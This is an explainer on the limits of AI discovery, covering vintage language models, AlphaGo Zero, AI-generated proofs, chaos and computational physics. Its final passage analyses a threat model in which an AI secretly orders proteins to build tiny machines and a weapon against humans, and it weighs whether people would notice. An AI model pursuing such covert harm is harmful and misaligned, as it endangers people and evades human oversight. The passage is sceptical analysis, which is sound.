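In Zahavy's view, language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but cannot perform the kind of abduction that Einstein needed for general relativity. He argues that induction would not have worked because Newton's theory had almost no errors to learn from. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors might have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan and stopped there. Deduction would not have worked either, because it needs the equivalence principle as a starting point. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached that principle by imagining how falling would feel, and that a model trained on words has no such experience to use. He suggests giving AI systems realistic simulated worlds where they could, for example, cut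 a lift's cable and see what happens.

He also concedes that a language model that started with the specific assumptions Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive the theory, and might find errors like Grossmann's. It might also detect the conflict between Newtonian time and Maxwell's equations. But he claims it couldn't produce the principle that resolves such a conflict.

An unexplained coincidence can count against a theory, as small prediction errors do. Newton's theory doesn't explain why all objects fall at the same rate, which Eötvös confirmed to one part in a billion. If the ratio of an object's gravitational mass to its inertial mass could have been anything from zero to two, his result gives about 30 bits of support to a theory that requires a ratio of exactly one. Adding this equality to Newton's theory as an extra rule removes most of the disadvantage, but the rule remains unexplained.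 A system that looked for simpler explanations as well as better predictions would therefore have had a reason to look for an alternative to Newton's theory.

Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is also theoretical, and his paper doesn't test it on any model. Einstein's account of his thinking shows how one person found the principle, but there may be other ways to find it.

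### Models that have never heard of Einstein

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911, then testing whether it could rediscover general relativity. He thinks this test could help show whether an AI has general intelligence. Several groups have since built vintage language models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date.

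| Model | Parameters | Text from before | Einstein's relevant work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 3.3 billion | 1900 | None |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | About the end of 1913 | Special relativity and the equivalence principle |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1931 | The complete theory |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and more of them generally allow it to learn more.)

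Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built a model called Machina Mirabilis and tried to get it to produce quantum theory and both theories of relativity. According to Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation. But it usually failed, and mostly imitated the language of old physics texts without seeming to understand how the observations were connected. Hla even gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which Zahavy says a model could not have invented, but it failed to use that too.

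A 1911 cutoff would give the model much of the same help, because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and a complete collection of physics up to 1911 would include it. The model would still have to find the curved geometry and the final equations, but Zahavy considers that mostly deduction. A cutoff before 1907 would better test the jump Zahavy says is missing. The collection would also need to include German text, since Einstein published in German and talkie's developers used mainly English text.

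*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model that has read about relativity but not about digital computers. Its developers showed it example programs in Python and asked it to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. It solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In its best-known success, it was shown a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is far from inventing anything, but the developers found that models trained only on old text slowly improve at this test as they get larger.

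Keeping later knowledge out of such a model is difficult. Despite its 1930 cutoff, talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* explains that an old book may have a newer preface or footnotes, and that library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. The developers also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers during training, which could let in modern ideas too. In a 1911 test, one stray footnote about curved space could produce a false success.

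Poor scans cause the opposite problem. In the developers' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. A vintage model might therefore fail at physics partly because the transcriptions of its physics books were full of errors.

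The results are weak evidence of what the best AI of 2026 could do, because vintage models are tiny in comparison. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions, while Kimi K3, a current model, scored 94.4. Even a modern model with about half as many parameters as talkie scored slightly higher, at 25.5. If talkie gets basic facts about its own period wrong, its failure to go beyond that period is not surprising.

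Levine and his colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level vintage model in the summer of 2026. In June, talkie was the largest vintage model listed in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the paper that introduced TypewriterLM. *Chronologic* still used talkie in September, and nobody seems to have released a larger vintage model by December.

The shortage of historical text is also an obstacle. The talkie team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Less text exists from before 1911. Unless AI systems learn more from each page, nobody can train a model as capable as those of 2026 on historical text alone. A superintelligence that needed as little data as Yudkowsky imagines would not have this problem, so the test may become practical only once AI is much closer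 to his description.

### Orbits and invented laws

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by testing AI on simulated data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the paths of planets in many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. They wanted to see whether it had learned the law of gravity or only how to continue the orbits. It predicted the paths well, but when they examined what it had learned about force, they found a different wrong law of gravity for each solar system.

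Sendhil Mullainathan, the senior researcher, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that scientists can test whether an algorithm predicts well but also need a way to test whether it has understood. Vafa compares Kepler and Newton, who could both predict planetary orbits, but Newton's ideas also worked for new problems, such as the fall of an apple.

This was a small specialised model, and it didn't need Newton's law to predict a planet's next position, because fitting an ellipse to the past positions is enough. Other researchers later trained a similar model, with changes that included limiting it to the last few positions, and it learned something much closer to Newton's forces. But they knew which law they were looking for and chose the changes accordingly.

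A language model that can run experiments can be compared more fairly with a scientist. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, built such a system and called it Albert. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. Albert had three to six instruments in each world and up to 24 hours. One part of Albert proposed hypotheses, another chose which to test, and a third ran the experiments.

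With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the world of cause and effect. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every rule about cause and effect but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, so GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of the roughly 25 rules overall. These scores are somewhat generous, because ARIA reported the best of three attempts and didn't subtract points for wrong rules. ARIA also found that the models released over the previous six months had improved greatly.

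Albert's successes count against the idea that language models can only repeat laws they have read about, since the rules were deliberately unlike those on Earth. But people had designed the instruments, and an experimenter can learn a good deal from them about what is worth measuring. Einstein and his predecessors had to work out for themselves which quantities mattered.

*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) gives agents similar tasks and also grades their explanations. In one invented world, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 16 rounds of experiments and discovered that gravity weakened in proportion to distance, not its square. It correctly explained that gravity would behave this way in two dimensions, yet its explanation scored only 4 out of 10. This force law is a known result, so the model may have recognised it rather than invented it.

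*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses simulated rooms containing moving balls and changes one physical law in most of the rooms. One room has ordinary physics and a grey tile that does nothing. It is a useful control because any new law an agent reports there is a false positive.

### Choosing which ideas to pursue

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into three broad categories: new predictions or solutions, such as a better weather forecast; new equations or laws; and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as relativity. As of July 2026, they had found AI discoveries in the first two categories but none in the third.

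Shalyt and colleagues also argue that AI is going through the history of physics backwards. People first predicted eclipses from patterns, then found laws such as Kepler's, and later found principles that explained the laws. Early AI programs searched for explicit equations, while more recent successes, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes, give accurate answers without a theory people can read. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to what developers have chosen to build, so it isn't good evidence of what AI could do if developers aimed for theories.

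Their explanation for the missing discoveries differs from Zahavy's. They see no fundamental limit on AI's creativity, partly because AI had already produced surprising constructions in mathematics. They say new ideas are easy to produce and the hard part is judging which ones deserve years of work. The best physicists have a feel for this but rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards what most experts would say, whereas Einstein stuck with an unusual idea for about a decade. AI agents showed a similar weakness in LabBench when they had to choose a laboratory's next experiment.

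A real Bayesian superintelligence would also have to decide which theories to work out in detail, because it wouldn't have unlimited computing power to keep every theory on its list and wait for the data.

Shalyt and colleagues consider the possibility that physics itself limits what AI can discover, because the remaining theories are too complicated or too hard to test. This might be the explanation if AI could find simple laws in artificial worlds and rediscover relativity from old texts, yet made no comparable discovery about the real world.

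Quantum gravity, the long-sought combination of relativity and quantum theory, may be such a case. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed a theory of it after working extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the proposal covers only space without matter, where it gives finite answers to calculations that normally produce infinities. It also reproduces the accepted formula for black hole entropy. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt".

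Even if the proposal holds up, nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, so matching the formula shows that the proposal agrees with other theories but doesn't test it against observation. Science 2.0 notes that physicists have several candidates for quantum gravity and lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. A superintelligence could propose better candidates and might think of a cheaper experiment, but somebody would still have to do it.

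Fundamental physics is also unusually well suited to learning from little data, because the same short equations apply to apples and planets. Shalyt and colleagues warn that much of chemistry, biology and the physics of materials may have no comparably simple theory, because processes at very different scales affect each other. Most new medicines and materials depend on such systems. Physicists have known the basic laws that govern atoms and molecules for about a century, but a superintelligence would still have to calculate what those laws imply for a particular protein or alloy, or find out by measurement.

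## Where has computation already replaced long experience?

AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, worked out from the rules alone what people had learned about the board game Go over thousands of years. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules are short, but they allow about 10¹⁷² positions, far too many for anyone to check. People built up their knowledge of Go by playing millions of games and passed it on in proverbs and books, but AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge.

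### Learning Go from the rules

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes in a position and produces two things: a probability *p* for each possible move, and an estimate *v* of who will win, from −1 to +1. At first the network's settings are random, so it plays random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it improves by repeating three steps:

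1. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 ways the game might continue, concentrating on moves the network rates highly. This search gives each move a new probability *π*, which is usually a better guide than *p* because it comes from looking ahead.
2. The program chooses moves using *π*, playing both sides until the game ends. The rules then settle the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
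3. Training adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to *π* and *v* closer to *z*.

For each position, training tries to reduce the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term grows as the network's predictions of the winner get worse, and the second grows as its move probabilities diverge from the search's. The third term discourages large values of the network's adjustable numbers *θ*, which helps stop it memorising particular games. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, so the program always has an opponent as good as itself.

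DeepMind trained two versions and matched each against an earlier program that had learned partly from human games.

| Training time | Games against itself | Opponent | Opponent's record against people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 | 100–0 |
| 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 89–11 |

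The program rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play some previously unknown ones more often. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network started out stronger and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program accumulated "thousands of years of human knowledge" in a few days. So in Go, an agent did rebuild a whole body of knowledge without seeing any of it. The program started with no knowledge of how to play well, but its designers supplied fast chips, a network suited to grids, and a search method that earlier researchers had invented for Go programs.

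The program also needed far more practice than a person does. Someone who played three games a day for fifty years would finish about 55,000 games. The three-day version played about 90 times as many, at about 19 games per second, and the forty-day version played about 530 times as many. AlphaGo Zero is therefore evidence that a machine can get through an enormous amount of experience quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether a machine could manage with less.

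### Blind spots

Programs that learn this way can beat every human champion and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which also learned by playing itself. The training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs.

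The attacker wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect. Searching for longer helped KataGo only a little. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, the attacker won 72% of the games. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The same attack works on at least five other strong programs, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

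Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing the weakness:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker, but some further training brought the attacker's win rate back up to 92%.
- The researchers put a defender and an attacker through nine rounds of training against each other. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of its games, though it did worse when the defender searched further ahead.
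- They built a Go program around a different kind of neural network. It fell for the same trick.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may never meet the situations that would expose its mistakes. Human players learn from opponents with many styles and odd ideas, so their tradition may contain knowledge that self-play misses. For example, beginners soon learn about ladders, a simple chase that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, and another superhuman program, ELF OpenGo, often mishandled them, as *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes.

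The attacks on KataGo show that a program can play far above the human level and still make elementary errors, even in a game with perfect information and while its developers are trying to fix it. A similar trick might not work against a superintelligence. The attackers practised against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it could not learn from its defeats. An agent that noticed it was losing could change its approach, and people fighting it might get only one attempt.

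### Why self-play worked

Go suits this method because its rules fully define the game, so whatever a program learns in simulation holds in real games. The simulator also helped during matches, when the program used it to search possible moves. With search, the version trained for forty days scored 5,185 on a rating scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, it scored 3,055, slightly below the first AlphaGo, from 2015.

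Trials were also quick, since a move took about 0.4 seconds of computing, and every game ended with an indisputable result. Without reliable results, the program would have learned very little from 4.9 million games.

Laboratory work has none of these advantages. GPT-5's robotic laboratory ran about 36,000 experiments in six months. At that pace, 4.9 million experiments would take about 68 years. A mind that learned more from each experiment would need fewer of them, but it could not learn by practising on a huge scale, as AlphaGo Zero did.

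### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can definitively check an attempted mathematical proof, and each attempt takes few resources, even though mathematics has no board to simulate. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in Lean, a programming language designed for the purpose, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the basic axioms. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Lean's chief architect compares proving theorems to playing a game, describing Lean as one mathematician's favourite computer game (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

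In 2026 AI systems began solving well-known open problems in large numbers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results that the company's model found with about $2,000 of computing in total, each with a Lean proof. In September another OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. The proof took roughly 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

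On October 6 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, produced by an unreleased model. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and an average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. If every attempt took three hours, all 4,000 would take one copy of the model 12,000 hours, or about 16 months. With 4,000 copies running at once, they would take three hours.

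If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. A similar share of new drugs get through human trials, but developing a drug that fails can take years and cost many millions of dollars, compared with a few hours of computing for a failed proof.

Only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs when OpenAI released them, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*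 (2026) reports. That list would help show what kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

Lean also cannot check whether a theorem matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). And a verified proof can differ from the written one that comes with it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)), though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. The same article reports that, in late October, an OpenAI model disproved a long-held assumption about how slow any algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT must be.

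### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where a particular function equals zero all lie on one line. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. By the next day, Lean's developers and users had confirmed that it proves the original statement without extra assumptions, and a mathematician at the University of Waterloo had repeated the checks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks.

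Alpöge and Claude started with everything that mathematicians had learned in 167 years of trying, so their proof was not simply a speed-up of about 1,450 times. In his announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler version of the problem. Alpöge also found the first promising combination of ideas and chose where to apply it, and Claude then went far beyond him in the last stages.

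The main difference from AlphaGo Zero is that the models behind the 2026 results had read an enormous amount of human mathematics, so they extended existing knowledge rather than rebuilding it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that an earlier OpenAI proof, of a weaker version of the hypothesis, used many things people had "toyed with" but never put together. At first glance, he thought the full proof was quite different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Nobody has tested whether a model that knew only the axioms could come close to either proof.

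There is also some evidence that human mathematicians were getting closer on their own. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written more than 900 pages of a different proof without AI, although he says it still has problems. If he can fix them, the Riemann hypothesis will be another case of independent discovery, like calculus and the telephone.

Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments in his proof. Mathematicians are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations, and their attempt is a good test of Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything that can be explained. Meanwhile, they can rely on the theorem without understanding why it is true, much as cassava growers relied on their recipe without knowing why it worked.

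People disagree about what the proof implies for other fields. Yudkowsky, in a comment Mowshowitz also quotes, says the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Both views could be right if few other fields offer a definite test.

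AI research is a mixed case. A program can score a new training method, but the score may poorly predict how well the resulting model does things nobody measured. Testing a method on a large model can also take weeks and many chips. Breaking into computers fits Yudkowsky's description better, because an attacker with a copy of the software can try an attack repeatedly and see whether it works.

### AlphaFold's borrowed experience

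In 2017 Silver and Hassabis hoped that techniques like AlphaGo Zero's could help with protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Three years later, their company's AlphaFold system largely solved the problem of predicting these shapes, but it used different techniques.

AlphaGo Zero can play through a game, but simulating a protein as it folds means calculating the forces between thousands of atoms. That takes so much computing that researchers can do it only for small proteins or short periods. AlphaFold instead predicts the final shape directly. It learned to do this from shapes that laboratories had already measured, often by firing X-rays at protein crystals, which can take months or years for a single protein. The public Protein Data Bank has collected these measurements since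 1971 and held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained the 2020 version.

AlphaFold also compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids in the chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they are probably touching in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. The system therefore draws on half a century of laboratory work and a much longer history of mutation and natural selection. Its accuracy falls when a protein has few known relatives.

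After learning from this record, AlphaFold could replace many new experiments. It has predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured. So computation can replace experiments even without an exact simulator, if people have already done many similar experiments and recorded the results in a consistent form, which they haven't done for a kind of machine that nobody has built.

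### Learning from experience instead of text

Computation has replaced long experience where a program could make huge numbers of attempts inside a computer and reliably tell which ones worked. AlphaFold is an exception because it relied on other people's attempts. Even ideal conditions don't guarantee that a program will learn everything people know, since the Go programs had such conditions and still missed things that amateurs know.

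David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero project, wants to extend its approach to knowledge in general. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argue that AI trained on human text will run short of good material and struggle to go beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn continuously from the results of their own actions. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this idea. As of December 2026, the strongest general models are still trained first on human text.

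One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems in Lean. It began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated another hundred million through practice. It could learn from the proofs it generated because Lean checked them automatically. This supports Silver and Sutton's view in mathematics, where a way to check proofs automatically already existed.

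For other fields, they propose judging an agent's actions by measurements of the world, such as a patient's heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. These provide much worse feedback than a game of Go. An exam result arrives after months of lessons, and a change in carbon dioxide could take years to show and have many causes besides the agent's actions. An agent could practise in a simulation it had built from past observations, but it might then learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

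Silver and Sutton accept part of this objection. They write that an AI that depends on physical experience has to wait for its actions to take effect, and that a new drug would still need real-world trials however well an AI had designed it. They see this delay as a possible safety advantage because it might slow an AI's self-improvement.

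## What do physics and computation rule out?

Physics limits how fast a computer can run, however well a mind learns by practising inside it. It also limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather and how exactly anyone can calculate what a molecule will do. Sceptics cite such limits as evidence that a superintelligence would be less powerful than people fear. But a limit far above what people can do gives little reassurance, so it helps to quantify each one.

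### Energy and speed

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information:

*kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the formula gives about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

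Estimates of how much computing a brain does vary enormously. Suppose it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, a middling estimate, and that each operation erases a thousand bits. Landauer's limit would allow a machine to do this on about 3 milliwatts, so a perfectly efficient machine could do about 7,000 times as much as a brain on the same power. Even more may be possible, because Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle calculate without erasing anything.

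An AI can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second on 700 watts. A million of them would match a brain running a million times faster, the speed Yudkowsky assumed in 2011. They would draw 700 megawatts, about as much as a very large data centre.

Getting one mind to think that fast is harder because its parts have to communicate. A nerve signal takes roughly a hundredth of a second to cross the brain. In a millionth of that time, light travels three metres. A mind that was a million times faster and just as closely connected would therefore have to fit into a small room. A million H100s would not fit there, and they could not be kept cool if they did. Physics limits serial speed much more tightly than it limits the number of slower minds that can work in parallel.

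The most generous limit comes from Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, who calculated in 2000 that one kilogram of matter can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, more than 10³⁵ times the estimate for the brain. But a computer could reach this limit only by turning its entire mass into energy, which would make it resemble a nuclear explosion, so the limit is almost no guide to machines that anyone could build.

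### Chaos and forecasting

Some events would remain unpredictable even with unlimited computing power. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so a slight error in the initial measurement soon makes the forecast useless.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out an example for the research group AI Impacts. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the others. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its expected path, it hits a part of the disk that faces in a slightly different direction. The bounce doubles this difference in angle, and the ball then drifts further off course on its way to the next disk. The error grows at each bounce by a factor of at least

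2*L*/*R* = 5

An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to make the ball miss a disk. Someone who could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Improving the measurement a millionfold, to the width of an atom, adds only about nine more bounces.

Heninger says that quantum mechanics makes atomic precision the absolute limit. That seems too strict for a steel ball weighing about 80 grams. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty principle would allow a starting error ten million times smaller. But this would make only ten more bounces predictable, for a total of about 22, so Heninger's main point still holds.

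When errors in a system keep doubling, measuring it a thousand times more precisely delays a given error by only about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If errors in weather forecasts always doubled every two days, this would extend forecasts by about twenty days. But errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow within hours, then spread to larger weather systems. Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that this might put a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, however good the measurements.

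Weather forecasts could have a fixed limit. Suppose errors take five days to spread to the largest weather systems from systems half their size, and each step between smaller sizes takes 63% as long as the step above it, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. Measuring ever smaller features would then extend the forecast by 3.2 days, then 2.0, then 1.3, and so on, but the total would never exceed 5/(1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days.

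Meteorologists have long put the limit of weather prediction at about two weeks, and *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* uses the same figure. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged it in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025). They adjusted the starting data for GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to give the best possible forecasts of weather in 2020. This cut errors at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

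Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to choose the adjustments. When they gave the same adjusted data to a different AI model, its errors fell by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's flaws. Another study found that one such AI model does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so these models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit is less certain than it once seemed, but nobody has beaten it with a real forecast of day-to-day weather.

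Forecasters also still had room to improve below that limit. Google DeepMind says its hurricane model can predict a storm's path at least a day further ahead than a leading conventional model, with about the same accuracy. An extra day is very valuable to people who have to evacuate a city, but it is modest compared with what people sometimes imagine a superintelligence could foresee.

### Steering without predicting

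*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Heninger at AI Impacts, argues that chaos makes some important things about the future impossible to know, even with arbitrarily high intelligence. Critics reply that an agent can often get what it wants without knowing them. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the board by catching the ball on a flipper and then aiming for a ramp they can hit reliably.

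A commenter in *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the LessWrong discussion of Heninger's article, thinks the best players' performance undermines his conclusion about skill. They can keep a ball in play for days, and usually stop because of fatigue. Someone who really needed a high score could also open the back of the machine or drag the ball around with a magnet.

Frequent corrections can control chaotic motion, even between the disks. If a player could nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its path after every bounce, the error would reach only half a millimetre before the next nudge, and the ball could keep bouncing indefinitely. Experimental fusion reactors also depend on fast corrections, because their plasma would escape in milliseconds without magnets that respond faster than it can move. An upside-down pendulum will stay upright without any prediction if its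 pivot vibrates fast enough.

The commenter concludes that speed, good predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. This would help a fast mind, which could react before errors had time to grow. The commenter adds that chaotic systems take little effort to steer, because small pushes have large effects. That is true only for someone who knows which push to give. A small disturbance today might prevent a hurricane next month, but finding the right one would require the kind of forecast that chaos rules out.

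Control also requires sensors and a way to act on their readings. The operators of a fusion reactor have magnets all around the plasma, but nobody has anything similar for the atmosphere or a national economy. An AI running a factory could correct its mistakes every second, so it would depend much less on its predictions than an AI that had to act once, in secret, and could not observe the results until it was too late.

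AI Impacts also describes an argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that extra skill helps less with long-term goals. They argue that detailed prediction is possible over short periods, but that over longer ones even the best planner has to rely on rules of thumb. A superintelligent chief executive's ten-year plans might therefore be only slightly better than a human's.

*Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a LessWrong discussion of the article, includes the reply that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. A ten-year plan can also consist of thousands of short steps, with a chance to change course after each. An agent that was slightly better at each step could end up far ahead, even if Barak and Edelman are right that nobody can write a brilliant ten-year plan in advance.

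### Calculating what matter will do

A chemist who wants to predict how a new material will behave knows the relevant laws and may have good enough measurements, but the exact calculation is enormous.

An electron's spin has two possible states, up and down. Two electrons have four combinations of these states, three have eight, and a full quantum description needs a separate number for each combination. Describing the spins of 300 electrons therefore takes 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, numbers, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Each extra electron doubles the amount of memory needed, so a computer with a thousand times as much memory can handle only ten more electrons.

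titotal, the computational physicist who criticised Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, thinks people who worry about superintelligence pay too little attention to such costs. An AI that can read Wikipedia has no need to deduce the laws of physics, but it still has to use them. To describe the 28 electrons in a small piece of salt crystal on a coarse grid, with only ten points in each direction, takes about 10⁸⁴ numbers.

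Physicists avoid this problem by using approximations. titotal's main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. One method, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Another, GW, more accurately models how electrons affect each other, but its running time grows with the fourth power. titotal illustrates the difference with an imaginary supercomputer that takes a minute to do the smallest LDA calculation.

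| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. The best form of GW is much more accurate, but in the results titotal cites, it was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No practical method could guarantee an error below 1% for every material.

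Extra computing power helps these approximations much more than it helps the exact description. With a million times the computing power, LDA could handle 100 times as many electrons in the same time, and GW about 32 times as many. The exact description could handle about 20 more particles.

titotal applies this to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI orders proteins from a laboratory and uses them to build tiny machines. The AI would have to predict how the proteins behave, how the first machines would build the next ones, and how the resulting weapon would affect every human body. titotal puts the chance that at least one step is too hard to calculate at above 99%, while stressing that the judgements about individual steps are guesses. An AI that couldn't calculate a step would have to experiment, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

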